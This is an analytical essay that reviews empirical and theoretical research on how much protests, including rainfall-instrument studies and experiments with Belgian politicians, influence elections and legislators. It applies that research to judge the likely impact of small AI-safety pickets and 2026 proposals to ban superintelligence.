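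Madestam and colleagues also found that eighteen months after a dry rally, residents were more likely to oppose higher taxes on large incomes and to dislike President Obama. They think the rallies brought together local activists, who then formed groups, persuaded people they knew and got voters to the polls. They cite Skocpol and Williamson, who interviewed Tea Party members and found that people who had met at a rally or another protest often went on to start a local group together.

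The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because the estimates for the two years are imprecise enough that the effect could have shrunk a little. Rain in 2009 also led to smaller rallies in 2010, so representatives in wet districts received a second misleading signal when they should have been correcting the first. The change in opinions is better evidence, although it comes from a survey of only about 1,150 people. Madestam and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate persuasion from stronger organisation or from people getting into the habit of protesting.

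The explanation matters a lot for small protests. A rally of two dozen people gives politicians only weak evidence of public opinion, but it brings together plenty of people to start a local group.

### Four days in France

On 21 April 2002 the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round of the French presidential election. On 1 May about 1.5 million people marched against him in around 300 places. The second round was held four days later, which left almost no time to build networks of activists.

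Lagios, Méon and Tojerow (2022), in *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It?*, found that rain again cut attendance by about half. Villagers who want to march usually go to the nearest town, so rain in their own village is a poor guide to attendance, and the study accounted for this. According to their simulation, Le Pen would have won 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points more of the vote without the marches. The marches didn't decide the election, since he lost by 82 percent to 18.

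Madestam and colleagues found that the effects of the Tea Party rallies were local, but the effects of the French marches spread to places that had no march, and were stronger where local newspapers sold more copies. Lagios and colleagues also found that, in a survey from the days after the second round, people in towns with bigger marches were less likely to say they had voted for Le Pen in the first round. The marches of 1 May took place ten days after the first round, so they can't have changed those votes, but they seem to have made people less willing to admit to them. The researchers take this as a sign that the marches reinforced a social norm against supporting the far right.

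This is a good reason to think crowds can work through publicity and shame as well as through networks. But while 1.5 million people can credibly show that voting for someone is unacceptable, two dozen people outside an AI company would struggle to show the same about working there.

### When rain made no difference

About three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after President Trump's first inauguration. In *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, Larreboure and González (2021) tried to repeat the Tea Party method, but rain did not predict turnout. One explanation they offer is that the marchers had different motives from the Tea Party protesters. Strong anger or fear may make people willing to march in the rain.

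They then had an algorithm search 50 weather measures for the best predictors of turnout. It selected the day's temperature relative to the January norm. Using this as the instrument, they estimated that 1,000 extra marchers, about the size of an average county's protest, raised the vote share of women and ethnic-minority candidates in the 2018 House elections by about 13 percentage points. That came to about 3,000 votes, most of which went to white women.

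The 13-point figure applies to an average county. In a city with 400,000 voters, it would mean that 1,000 marchers produced 52,000 extra votes, which is not believable.

There are also reasons to doubt the estimate for the average county. Searching through 50 measures is more likely to produce a chance match than testing one. Looking for measures that predicted turnout rather than votes limits this risk, and temperatures on the same date in earlier years did not predict turnout in 2017. But fewer people marched in places that were unusually warm. It is hard to see why a mild January day would keep people from marching, and so hard to guess what else the mild weather might have changed.

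| Protest | People | Effect of weather on turnout | Estimated political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1 May 2002 | 1.5 million | Rain cut it by about half | Le Pen's vote 0.9 to 2.8 points lower than without the marches |
| Tea Party, 15 April 2009 | 440,000 to 810,000 | Rain cut it by about half | Republican vote share up 1.9 points for each extra 0.1% of the population protesting |
| Women's March, 21 January 2017 | 3 million | None from rain; lower where unusually warm | Vote share of women and minority candidates up 13 points per 1,000 marchers in an average county |

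Studies of protests about race have had less uniform results. According to Lagios and colleagues, several American studies, including work by Klein Teeselink and Melios, show that protests against discrimination can increase support for measures against it, but can also polarise people.

### What else rain might change

Economists have used the weather as an instrument for many things besides protest, and each study assumes that the weather affected the outcome by only one route. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, points out that these assumptions can't all be true. Mellon's review of 289 studies found 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather. Each is a possible extra route from rain to votes, and many of the links are strong enough to overturn published results.

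In *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed an early draft of Mellon's paper and compared the problem to religion. He wrote that someone can believe in one of these effects only by disbelieving in all the others.

Most of the 194 variables probably matter little to a study of one wet day. A single shower can't ruin farmers the way a long drought can. Gaurav Sood, whose comments Gelman published alongside his own, likewise thought that studies of brief, local weather looked less suspect than studies of droughts or climate. But a wet day often falls in a wet week or month, as Mellon had warned, and the longer spell may have its own effects. In the Tea Party case, a wet spell in the spring of 2009 would have had to change how people voted in November 2010, which seems far-fetched unless it did so by affecting the protests.

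Sood's other worry was that researchers can measure rain in many ways and may settle on whichever works best. Madestam and colleagues reported several alternatives, and most of their results held up. But when they used only weather stations within ten miles of a district's centre, the effects on political opinions and on the 2009 voting scores were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

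In response to Mellon, Lagios and colleagues followed his advice and searched the literature for evidence that the weather four days before an election could affect the result. They found none. They also showed that rain on the day of the marches was unrelated to rain on polling day, which might have kept voters at home. Their conclusions held when they allowed for some direct effect of rain on votes. Larreboure and González ran a similar test for the Women's March and found that rain's direct effect on votes would have to be fairly large to cancel out their result.

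In *When do protests affect policy?*, Gelman calls the Tea Party study's use of rainfall "hocus-pocus". He argues that because neighbouring counties get wet together, the study's 2,758 counties amount to something more like five or ten independent observations. A reader named Chris, who teaches econometrics, replied that the researchers had adjusted for the usual chance of rain and had explicitly addressed the patchiness of rainfall. Another reader thought the true number of independent observations was at least ten times Gelman's. Gelman answered that he wasn't dismissing the paper but wouldn't treat its method as magic.

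Chris was right that the researchers had taken the problem seriously, but he wrongly believed they had compared counties within the same state. The published study adjusts only for four broad regions of the country. When Madestam and colleagues divided the country into nine areas instead, their estimates became less precise, and the effects on later rallies and donations sometimes lost statistical significance. The placebo dates are a better defence, because rainfall on those dates was patchy in the same way. They support the finding about turnout very strongly and the finding about votes only moderately.

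Gelman expects protests to make a difference anyway, mainly by getting likely supporters more involved, for example in writing to Congress, running for office or haranguing their relatives. Madestam and colleagues concluded something similar, but he had come to believe it without their study.

### Two dozen people in San Francisco

It is tempting to apply the Tea Party result to the rally outside OpenAI in October. San Francisco has about 830,000 inhabitants, so the share of the population protesting was

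24 / 830,000 = 0.0029 percent,

and the implied change in vote share is

0.0029 × 18.8 ≈ 0.05 percentage points.

If 400,000 people voted, that would be about 200 votes. The original study's margin of error allows anything from 0.01 to 0.1 points. The central estimate is far too small to notice in an election result, but it works out at about nine votes per protester for a single afternoon, which is suspiciously high.

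The calculation assumes that each additional protester has the same effect, however small the crowd. Rain moved turnout at the Tea Party rallies between roughly 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the population, equivalent to about 800 to 1,700 people in San Francisco. Some of the 542 rallies must have been much smaller, but the estimate is an average over all counties, so we can't tell from it what the smallest ones achieved. If newspapers ignore any crowd below 100, or a new local group needs 50 people at its first meeting, two dozen protesters could have no effect.

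A different curve can make small protests look far more effective. Lagios and colleagues used the logarithm of attendance, which means that each doubling of the crowd has the same effect. Their estimate implies that doubling a march lowered Le Pen's vote by about 0.28 percent of registered voters. (They attribute a 0.4-point drop to a 1 percent increase in attendance, which is a hundred times too large.) Taken literally, going from 12 protesters to 24 would achieve as much as going from 12,000 to 24,000, which is implausible in a large city. The formula fitted the French marches well enough, but we can't tell from data on large crowds which curve is right for tiny ones.

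People convinced by a Tea Party rally could also vote for a Republican in the November 2010 election. Someone convinced by the protesters outside OpenAI would have had no obvious candidate who supported a freeze on AI, so it isn't clear whose vote share the 0.05 points should be added to. Irreplaceable hopes to change this by making AI an issue in the 2028 elections, but those are two years away.

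Each Tea Party rally was also part of a much larger movement. National organisations, a fundraising committee and hundreds of thousands of people elsewhere were supporting the same cause on the same day, so the movement could make use of an extra protester in Ohio. The October walkout copied this model in 50 places. If two dozen people had turned out in each, the total would still have been less than a three-hundredth of the lowest estimate of Tea Party turnout.

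Rainfall studies measure the effect of protesters who would stay at home if it rained. Madestam and colleagues suggest that these people may be more moderate than other protesters, and that moderates may be better at influencing others. AI pickets consist largely of people who would come even in the rain. Organisers who believe in the power of a committed few can fairly object that rainfall studies don't measure the effect of such committed protesters.

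The estimates for the movement's own growth are easier to apply to a picket because they don't depend on a party or an election. Each additional Tea Party protester in 2009 was associated with 0.09 additional local organisers and 0.79 additional protesters in 2010. For a crowd of 24, that would be two new organisers and 19 protesters the following year. These figures also assume that the effect scales linearly with crowd size, but two new organisers is a plausible result for an afternoon's protest outside OpenAI. At the Tea Party's rate, though, a picket would shrink each year unless something else brought people in. Tea Party rallies were getting smaller across the country in 2010, so a cause that is gaining attention might do better.

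## Whether politicians respond to numbers or to commitment

People who picket over AI may well be unusually committed, so an official who sees them has to decide what to infer about everyone else in her district. Economists and political scientists have modelled what a rational official would conclude. In two experiments, researchers asked Belgian politicians how they would react to different kinds of protest.

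### What an official can learn from a crowd

Susanne Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) presents the best-known model. In it, each citizen knows something that the political leader doesn't. For example, an illustrator knows whether she has lost work to AI, and an engineer knows whether his employer skips safety tests. Some people have reason to protest, even though it is burdensome and they are tempted to free ride, because the leader draws information from the size of the crowd.

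Some citizens, whom Lohmann calls extremists, want a policy so much that they protest regardless of what they privately know. The word refers to their fixed preferences, not to violence. Apathetic moderates are nearly indifferent and stay at home. Activist moderates protest only if what they know suggests that something is wrong, so only their presence is informative. The leader therefore subtracts the number of extremists she expects from the total turnout, and changes the policy if the remainder passes a threshold.

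Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that worry about AI is widespread in her district. Thirty activists she knows by name gather outside her office. They would have come whether or not anyone else was worried, so her estimate stays at 50 percent.

A month later, 30 people she has never seen at a protest turn up, among them nurses, shopkeepers and a vicar. Say the chance of such a crowd is 40 percent if worry is widespread and 5 percent if it isn't (the numbers are invented). Her estimate becomes

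(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89.

A crowd of the same size has raised her estimate from 50 percent to 89 percent. If the vicar brought all 30 people on one minibus, though, her estimate should rise less, because one group decision to attend is weaker evidence than 30 separate decisions.

The activists' turnout would matter if it changed. If only five of the usual 30 came, the official might conclude that even the activists were losing interest. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, draws a similar point from Lohmann's work, that some protests may happen only because of what a politician would infer from their absence. Ending a monthly picket could therefore damage its cause even if officials had learned nothing from it for years.

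Hardly anyone expected an AI protest when two people stood outside Google DeepMind in 2023, so even one that small was a surprise. An official who follows the subject now expects PauseAI to turn up. She would learn more from newcomers, such as the illustrators who joined the London march in February 2026, but only if she could tell them from the regulars. She might be able to do that with a list of names, jobs and postcodes, but not easily from a photograph of two dozen people with placards.

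*Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) finds that protests can't convey citizens' private information to a policymaker if each citizen's information is too imprecise. Protests about human extinction face this problem, because very few people at a rally know anything about the chance of extinction that an official couldn't read for herself. Even a huge crowd would tell her more about how they might vote than about whether they are right. Staff at AI companies are an exception, and 20 of them protesting about their own employer could be very informative.

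People can also share what they know before they protest. Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini tested this in a laboratory and online in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*. Sharing information in groups significantly affected who protested and helped the policymakers in the experiment make better decisions.

### What the cost of protesting reveals

Opinion polls already show that most Americans worry about AI, but Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, gives officials a reason to trust actions over survey answers. Survey respondents gain nothing by being accurate, and their answers shift with the wording and order of the questions. A protest is a costly signal, an act that reveals how much people care because those who care little would not go to the trouble.

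The same essay includes a small model of a revolt. There are ten people, and the revolt succeeds if at least three join. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each has a private cost of joining, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A person joins if her cost is below the chance that she will be the decisive third rebel. If everyone uses the same cut-off, C, then C must equal the chance that exactly two of the other nine join:

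C = 36 × C² × (1 − C)⁷.

The solutions are 0, about 0.04 and about 0.28. At 0, nobody joins. At 0.28, each person has a 28 percent chance of joining, and on average nearly three do. People can therefore have selfish reasons to join even though others will share the benefit. Everyone who joined found it worth the sacrifice, so an observer who knows the sacrifice was large can infer from the turnout that the rebels wanted success very much.

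LaGina Gause, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, applies this reasoning to inequality. In *Costly Protest and Political Representation* (2022), Gause argues that groups with few resources can protest only when an issue matters a great deal to them, while groups with plenty can protest even when it matters less. A legislator who wants to be re-elected should therefore give more attention to the poorer group, because people who gave up a lot to protest may well punish that legislator at the next election. In *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (2020), Gause reports that roll-call votes in the US Congress fit the theory.

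The early AI protesters included a research engineer, a master's student and an Oxford student, and such people give up relatively little by spending an afternoon outside an office. By Gause's reasoning, 20 warehouse workers who gave up a shift to protest about AI would be more convincing to a legislator than 20 programmers with flexible hours. A programmer can make other sacrifices, such as risking a job at an AI company, but a legislator won't know about them unless someone tells her.

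Wouters and Walgrave (2017) note in *Demonstrating Power*, reviewing earlier research, that people with money and political skills find it easier to organise and to reach policymakers. An AI researcher who gains little by protesting outside a legislator's office may therefore still have a good chance of getting a meeting with the legislator.

A hunger striker's obvious sacrifice is excellent evidence of how much he cares, but poor evidence of how worried other people are. Hardly anyone would refuse food for a cause, however worried they were, so one or two hunger strikers could appear whether most people in a country were frightened of AI or only a few were. An official who reasons like the leader in Lohmann's model would count the striker as an extremist and subtract him from the turnout.

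A hunger strike might still persuade her to find out more. Rasmusen models a campaigner who knows whether voters agree with him and a politician who can find out only by making an effort. If she never checked, he would campaign even when voters disagreed. If she always checked, he would stop bluffing and she could stop checking. They settle on a compromise in which she checks some of the time:

chance of checking = 1 − (cost of campaigning / value of winning).

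If campaigning requires an activist to sacrifice a quarter of what winning is worth to him, the politician checks three times out of four whether voters agree with him. The more he sacrifices, the less often she needs to check, because bluffing becomes less worthwhile. But winning is worth an enormous amount to someone who believes that AI will kill everyone. Even a long hunger strike is a small sacrifice by comparison, so the politician should nearly always check.

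Rasmusen built the model for lobbying but says it applies equally to protests. In the model, campaigning that takes money or effort does the most good on obscure issues and when a politician is wrongly confident that she knows what voters want. AI was probably such an issue in 2023, when polls found widespread worry but hardly anyone was protesting.

Protesters can also show commitment by breaking the law. Glaeser and Sunstein (2015), in *A Theory of Civil Disobedience*, argue that a mild protest, such as a peaceful march, mainly shows how many people are unhappy, while people who risk punishment show how strongly they feel. Two dozen peaceful marchers could therefore show stronger feeling by risking arrest, but Glaeser and Sunstein also think that law-breakers usually discredit themselves. The exceptions they describe often involve a response so harsh that the public turns against the authorities,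 and arresting a few people for trespassing outside OpenAI is unlikely to have that effect.

Real politicians seem to notice both the size of a protest and the commitment of its participants. In *The Political Power of Protest*, Gillion studied American civil rights protests from the 1960s to the 1990s and identified features that made a protest more salient to politicians, including more than 100 participants, a duration of more than a day, the involvement of political organisations, a police presence, and arrests, injuries or property damage. The protest at Anthropic on the day its shares began trading had all of these except the duration, while a lone hunger striker may have only the duration.

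### Testing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

Charles Tilly listed four strengths that protesters try to display: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment (WUNC). Worthy protesters behave like respectable citizens, and united ones agree on what they want. Numbers show how many people care, and commitment shows that they won't give up easily. Tilly thought of these displays as performances, in which appearing to have the strengths matters more than having them.

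Tilly never spelled out how to measure the four features, and Wouters and Walgrave describe his claim as widely cited but untested. They tested it between March and May 2015 on 269 Belgian politicians, including 251 members of parliament, 12 ministers and six party leaders. Of the politicians they contacted, 65 percent took part. Interviewers visited the participants in their offices and showed each of them two invented television news reports, about a minute long, on a march for better treatment of asylum seekers.

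The researchers made 32 versions of the report by varying five features. The marchers either stayed calm or broke shop windows. They either shared one message or had different ones, with some calling for peace in Syria. Turnout was either about 500, "much less" than expected, or more than 5,000, much more than expected. The newsreader announced either that no further marches were planned or that this was the second march in ten days and another would follow. The fifth feature, whether Belgians marched alongside the asylum seekers, made no significant difference.

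After each clip, the politicians answered six questions on scales from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the answers into three scores for how much attention the politicians would give the protest, how much they agreed with it, and how willing they were to act, for instance by asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points each score is estimated to change when the protesters displayed the feature.

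| Feature | Attention | Agreement | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Unity | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Numbers | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Numbers and unity had statistically significant effects on all three scores. Worthiness had a significant effect only on agreement. Commitment had no significant effect on any of the scores, but it did make politicians more likely to say they would mention the protest to colleagues.

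These effects are small. A march with all four strengths raised politicians' willingness to act to 5.3, from 4.2 for a march with none. The politicians' existing views and positions mattered far more. According to the model, a left-wing, French-speaking asylum specialist who already sided fully with asylum seekers would score 9.5, and the opposite kind of politician would score 2.2. But Belgian politicians had been arguing about asylum for years, and Wouters and Walgrave expect protests to have more influence on newer issues, of which AI may be one.

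The experiment suggests that politicians respond more to numbers than to commitment, but the evidence is less clear than it looks in the table. The effect of numbers on willingness to act was 0.28 points larger than the effect of commitment. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a margin of error of about 0.31 points for that difference, so the two could be equally effective.

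The test of commitment was also weak. Announcing another march takes almost no effort, and to reinforce the message about commitment, the clips showed either a marcher shaking a clenched fist or one standing with his hands in his pockets. None of the politicians saw a hunger strike or a vigil that had gone on for years.

The clips also can't separate the effect of size from the effect of surprise. The larger march was ten times the size of the smaller one, and it had also beaten expectations while the smaller one had fallen short. In Lohmann's model, the surprise should matter, not the size itself. A march of 500 might have impressed the politicians quite a lot if organisers had expected only 50, but none of the clips showed a march like that.

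The study is hard to apply to AI protests, mainly because its "small" march had 500 people, about 20 times as many as stood outside OpenAI in October 2026. Every politician in the study also saw a protest of some kind, so the results can't show whether a disappointing march is better than none, which the organisers of a picket often need to know.

### Ten protesters or five hundred

*Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests* (Leuschner, 2024) tested crowds much closer to the size of an AI picket. In spring 2023, the study asked 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels to read a short description of a housing protest in their own municipality. Either 10 or 500 people took part, and either they chanted peacefully or some of them occupied an empty house and disturbed the neighbours. They demanded either that a vacant office be turned into affordable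 housing, which was specific, or that the housing crisis be resolved, which was vague.

Politicians were most responsive to peaceful protests. They were more willing to listen to the demands, meet the protesters and raise the issue within their party. Whether the demand was specific made no clear difference.

The effect of size was mixed. Politicians were not significantly more willing to listen to or meet 500 protesters than 10. They were more likely to raise the larger protest with party colleagues and less likely to ignore it, but also keener to have police secure the site and arrest troublemakers. Leuschner suggests they may have found it implausible to engage directly with such a large group.

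Size may have mattered more to the politicians in the earlier study because they watched two contrasting marches in a row and the newsreader told them which was a disappointment. The politicians in Leuschner's study read about only one protest, as people usually do, and nobody told them that 10 was a poor turnout. The two studies also measured different reactions. Ten people may be enough to get a politician to listen, which is a smaller step than asking a question in parliament.

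Leuschner also asked the politicians what share of the protesters they thought were their own voters. The average answer was 29 percent, or about three in a crowd of ten. Politicians who are willing to meet ten protesters when they expect only about three to be their voters are presumably thinking of others who agree but stayed at home, or believe that listening is part of the job.

Peacefulness raised the expected share of voters from 25 to 33 percent, while the larger crowd raised it by only 2.4 points, which could be chance. The politicians gave these estimates after saying how they would react, so some may have adjusted them to justify their reactions. Left-wing politicians expected about as many of their voters among the squatters as among the peaceful protesters, and were just as willing to listen to them. Politicians further to the right were more put off by the squatters. AI protesters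 need support from both left and right, which is a reason to avoid blockades.

In both experiments the politicians only reported what they would do. Telling a researcher that they would meet ten worried residents takes no effort, and most local politicians know that they are supposed to be responsive. By the standard Lohmann applies to surveys, these answers are weaker evidence than a diary entry for the meeting. Even a sincere intention may not produce results. UC San Diego's *Political Scientist LaGina Gause Probes the Power of Protest* notes that there is often a gap between wanting to address a problem and making meaningful improvements.

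### When commitment can stand in for numbers

A few committed people are most likely to succeed when they ask for something an official can grant easily and alone, such as a meeting or a question to a minister. Local decisions also suit small groups, because ten residents who come to every council meeting about a data centre may be a large share of everyone who has ever spoken to the council about it. If the same ten people ask a senator to vote for a treaty, the experiments give little reason to think that persistence would make up for their small number.

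Who the ten people are also matters. If they are the activists the official expected, their persistence mostly confirms what she already knew. If they include people who rarely protest, or who visibly gave something up to be there, she has reason to think others like them are worried.

Commitment can also work by prompting an official to check public opinion. If she meets 20 determined constituents and then looks up the polls, she will find that most voters share their worry about AI. She can't learn from either the polls or the meeting how many of those voters care enough to change their vote, but the two together may lead her to ask. If the cause were unpopular, checking the polls would hurt the campaigners.

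## Effects on legislative agendas and votes

Researchers have mostly found the influence of protest in the early stages of lawmaking. An MP who has just met ten worried constituents can put a question to a minister that week without anyone's permission, but she needs the support of hundreds of colleagues to change the law.

Petrow's *The Role of Social Movements in the Macro Political System* describes how a committee in the US Congress first holds hearings on a bill, amends it and sends it to the full chamber, which debates it and votes. Both chambers then have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it. Each stage needs the agreement of more people, many of whom have heard nothing from the protesters.

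The early stages also commit politicians to very little. On 10 December 2025 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent British MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can't vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that humans could not control. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, had drafted the bill. Private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

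Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, review eleven American studies of movements and political attention. Only three compared different stages of lawmaking, and these generally found more effect on hearings than on laws. An apparent effect on hearings can be misleading, because another of the eleven found that protests about women's issues followed congressional hearings instead of prompting them.

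### Belgium, 1993 to 2000

Walgrave and Vliegenthart examined whether the same pattern held outside the United States. They sorted 3,839 Belgian demonstrations into 25 issues, such as defence, education and the environment, and did the same for 10,556 parliamentary questions, 5,088 cabinet decisions and 1,198 laws. They then tested whether an issue got more attention after people had demonstrated about it. Because politicians tend to stay with a subject for weeks, they also allowed for how much attention each issue had already been getting.

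The number of demonstrations and their average size had different effects.

| Attention to the issue | One more demonstration | 1,000 more people per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in parliament | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Cabinet decisions | +0.7% | No clear effect |
| Laws passed | No clear effect | +0.9% |
| Newspaper front pages | +1.3% | +2.1% |
| Television news | No clear effect | +1.3% |

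These effects are tiny. The cabinet took about 0.67 decisions a week on the average issue, so a 0.7 percent rise amounts to one extra decision for every 215 demonstrations. The average issue had about 1.4 new laws every three months, and 1,000 more people at each demonstration would add roughly a hundredth of a law. The evidence for the effect on laws is also weak, because the result was statistically significant only in a one-sided test and would not have been in the usual two-sided one.

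The pattern across stages differs from the American one, since protest affected parliamentary questions least. Walgrave and Vliegenthart had expected this because the cabinet runs Belgian politics, so protesters target it directly, and Belgian laws don't begin as parliamentary questions. Protest may therefore have its clearest effect on the institution people expect to solve the problem, which doesn't always act at the earliest stage.

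Each extra demonstration about the environment, defence, development aid, transport or energy raised parliamentary attention to that issue by 12.6 percent. This is the most encouraging result for small groups, because the movements behind these issues had few members and no seats on official advisory bodies, which is also true of most AI protest groups. MPs asked roughly one question a week about the environment, so eight more demonstrations would lead to one more question. But the average environmental demonstration had 541 people, so each extra question would require more than 4,000 protesters.

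Demonstrations influenced politicians partly through the news. Newspapers and television covered an issue more after demonstrations about it, and parliament and the cabinet then gave more attention to what the media had covered. Television coverage rose only with the size of demonstrations, so a group that held many small ones was less likely to reach politicians this way.

Walgrave and Vliegenthart advise movements that want a new law to hold big demonstrations instead of many small ones. But their model can't show that small ones are useless, because it measures size as the average turnout on an issue. If 1,000 people march one week and 24 others march separately, the average drops to 512, and the model predicts slightly fewer laws than if the 24 had stayed at home. That prediction results from the averaging and is no reason to think the second group did any harm.

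### Protests compared with opinion surveys

The Belgian study didn't include opinion surveys, so politicians may have been responding to a worried public rather than to the demonstrators. In *The Public, the Protester, and the Bill*, Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters compared the influence of public opinion and protest in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, using data from between 1974 and 2011. For each of 12 issues, they measured its yearly share of new laws, its share of protests, and the share of people who named it the country's most important problem.

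Leaving out the smaller terms, their main result is

change in share of laws = −0.325 × L + 0.064 × S − 0.009 × P,

where L, S and P are the issue's shares of laws, survey answers and protests in the previous year. Suppose the share of people naming unemployment rises from 10 to 20 percent. The next year, its share of new laws rises by 0.064 × 10 = 0.64 percentage points. If people stay that worried, the share of laws keeps rising until the first term cancels the second, at 0.64 / 0.325, or about 2 points above where it started. (Bernardi and colleagues describe the effect as a 6 percent higher chance of legislation for each point of public concern, but both shares are percentages, so the figure is 0.06 points.)

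The estimated effect of protest is slightly negative and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from about −0.056 to +0.038, so protest could still have a positive effect up to a little over half the size of the surveys' effect.

Bernardi and colleagues also looked at each issue separately. Protest about social welfare was associated with more legislation. On housing, education and unemployment, protest made legislators respond more strongly to public concern, perhaps because these problems affect voters directly and can decide elections. With 24 tests, about one would look significant by chance. Five did, including a small negative effect on defence, so chance probably doesn't explain them all, though it could explain any one of them.

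These exceptions resemble Giugni's finding that protest works only alongside favourable public opinion. They suggest that protesters who talk about jobs or electricity bills have better prospects in a legislature than those who talk about extinction. A protest can't amplify a priority that few people hold, and polls showing that most Americans worry about AI don't show that they consider it a priority. The surveys in this study measured what people considered the country's biggest problem, and someone worried about AI can still name the cost of living.

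Petrow suspects that researchers find so little effect because they usually study one movement's effect on one policy. Petrow combined all American protests from 1972 to 1995 and found that liberal protests moved federal law in a liberal direction, though only indirectly, through public opinion and the Senate. Only the very best attended protests made a substantial difference.

### How members of Congress voted

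Roll-call votes, which record each member's choice, allow a stricter test because they show what politicians decided as well as what they discussed. In *The War at Home*, McAdam and Su compared protests against the Vietnam War, as reported in the *New York Times*, with congressional votes about the war from 1965 to 1973. They tested three ideas, none of which fitted the evidence well: that disruption forces concessions, that large and orderly crowds persuade legislators, and that protest changes public opinion, which then changes votes.

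| Kind of protest | Pace of voting on the war | Votes in favour of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Large demonstrations | Faster | Less likely |
| Violence or damage to property | Slower | More likely |

Lohmann's signalling model, in which officials learn from how many political moderates turn out, predicted that large demonstrations against the Vietnam War would increase both the number of congressional votes on the war and support for the marchers' position. The demonstrations did lead Congress to vote more often, but not the way the marchers wanted, possibly because large marches also encouraged supporters of the war to force votes. An AI protest group that brings about a vote on pausing AI development could likewise lose it, leaving legislators on record against a pause.

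The finding about violence is a poor guide for protesters today because Congress turned against the war during these years as American deaths mounted. It is hard to separate the effect of riots from that of the war itself.

Gillion gives an effect size for civil rights protests. For every ten protests in their district that they heard about, members of Congress became 1 percent more likely to support a bill the protesters favoured. If that means one percentage point, ten protests in each of the 435 House districts would change about four votes:

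435 × 0.01 = 4.35.

Changing four votes would take 4,350 protests. Four votes can decide a close bill, but organisers could hardly know in advance which bill would be close. One protest in each of 50 districts, roughly what Irreplaceable held in October 2026, would change about a twentieth of a vote. A small AI picket might have even less effect, since protests of fewer than 100 people were less salient to politicians in Gillion's study.

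Gause tested her theory that sacrifice makes a protest more convincing, using roll-call votes from three Congresses between 1991 and 1996 and data on protests about civil rights, civil liberties and minority issues. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of people who protested than of people who didn't, and they favoured low-income, minority and grassroots protesters over groups with more resources. This is better evidence for the value of commitment than the Belgian experiments, because politicians risk more by casting a vote than by answering a survey. But Congress voted on these subjects often, and many of the protesters belonged to communities that their representatives already knew well.

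In all three studies, protest and voting might share a cause, because people may protest most in districts whose representatives were going to support them anyway. Madestam and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their rainfall study and still found that Tea Party rallies led to more conservative voting in Congress. Protest can also influence legislators by changing what voters think, but Gethin and Pons found that more recent waves of protest rarely did that.

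### The protests that nobody recorded

Researchers can only count protests that left a record, which for most of these studies means a newspaper report. Gause, like McAdam and Su, relied on the *New York Times*. Their data would include a protest by two dozen people outside an office in San Francisco only if a newspaper based 2,500 miles away had reported it.

Walgrave and Vliegenthart also searched Belgian police archives, and found 49 percent of their demonstrations only there. Those demonstrations averaged 566 participants, compared with 7,000 for the ones that appeared in the police files and in both of the newspapers they used. So even the demonstrations that the newspapers missed were, on average, more than 20 times the size of the OpenAI rally. The study also counted only demonstrations in which people marched from one place to another, so it would have excluded a picket, vigil or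 hunger strike of any size.

The gap could bias the results in either direction. If small pickets do influence legislators, a district with several unreported ones will look like a district with none, and protest will seem less effective than it is. On the other hand, when an issue is already in the news, editors are more likely to send a reporter to a protest and legislators are more likely to debate the issue. Reported protests will therefore tend to coincide with political attention even if they do nothing to cause it.

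Walgrave and Vliegenthart argue that the missing events matter little, because people in power may not know about protests that the media ignore. This is reasonable for a national government, but less convincing for an MP who walks past 20 constituents on the way into her office.

### AI in Parliament and Congress

AI protesters usually gather where the companies are. Those outside OpenAI can approach a few members of Congress at most as constituents, and many of the people who marched through King's Cross in February 2026 presumably voted elsewhere. Gillion's results concern protests in a representative's own district, so they support Miller's idea of 20 volunteers in every constituency more than they support another rally outside a lab.

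There have also been too few votes on AI safety for anyone to repeat these studies. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders said that candidates had "got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Irreplaceable's walkout can't have prompted the bill, because it came four weeks later.

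Sanders argued for a ban again in a Senate speech in early December, this time citing the November midterms, in which voters had passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. He called the results "an unmistakable message" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). People who fear extinction are spread across every district and have seldom had anything to vote on, unlike the opponents of a data centre, who live near it and vote in the same place.

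There seems to be no published case of a legislator saying that an AI safety protest led to a question, a bill or a vote. Legislators have credited campaigners for other kinds of help. Mohamed began his Westminster Hall speech by thanking Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping him prepare. He also urged MPs to read the briefing PauseAI had sent them, but he didn't mention its protests. Later in the debate, the Labour MP Sarah Russell said she could see people from ControlAI in the public gallery (Parallel Parliament). On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened a House of Lords debate on a moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

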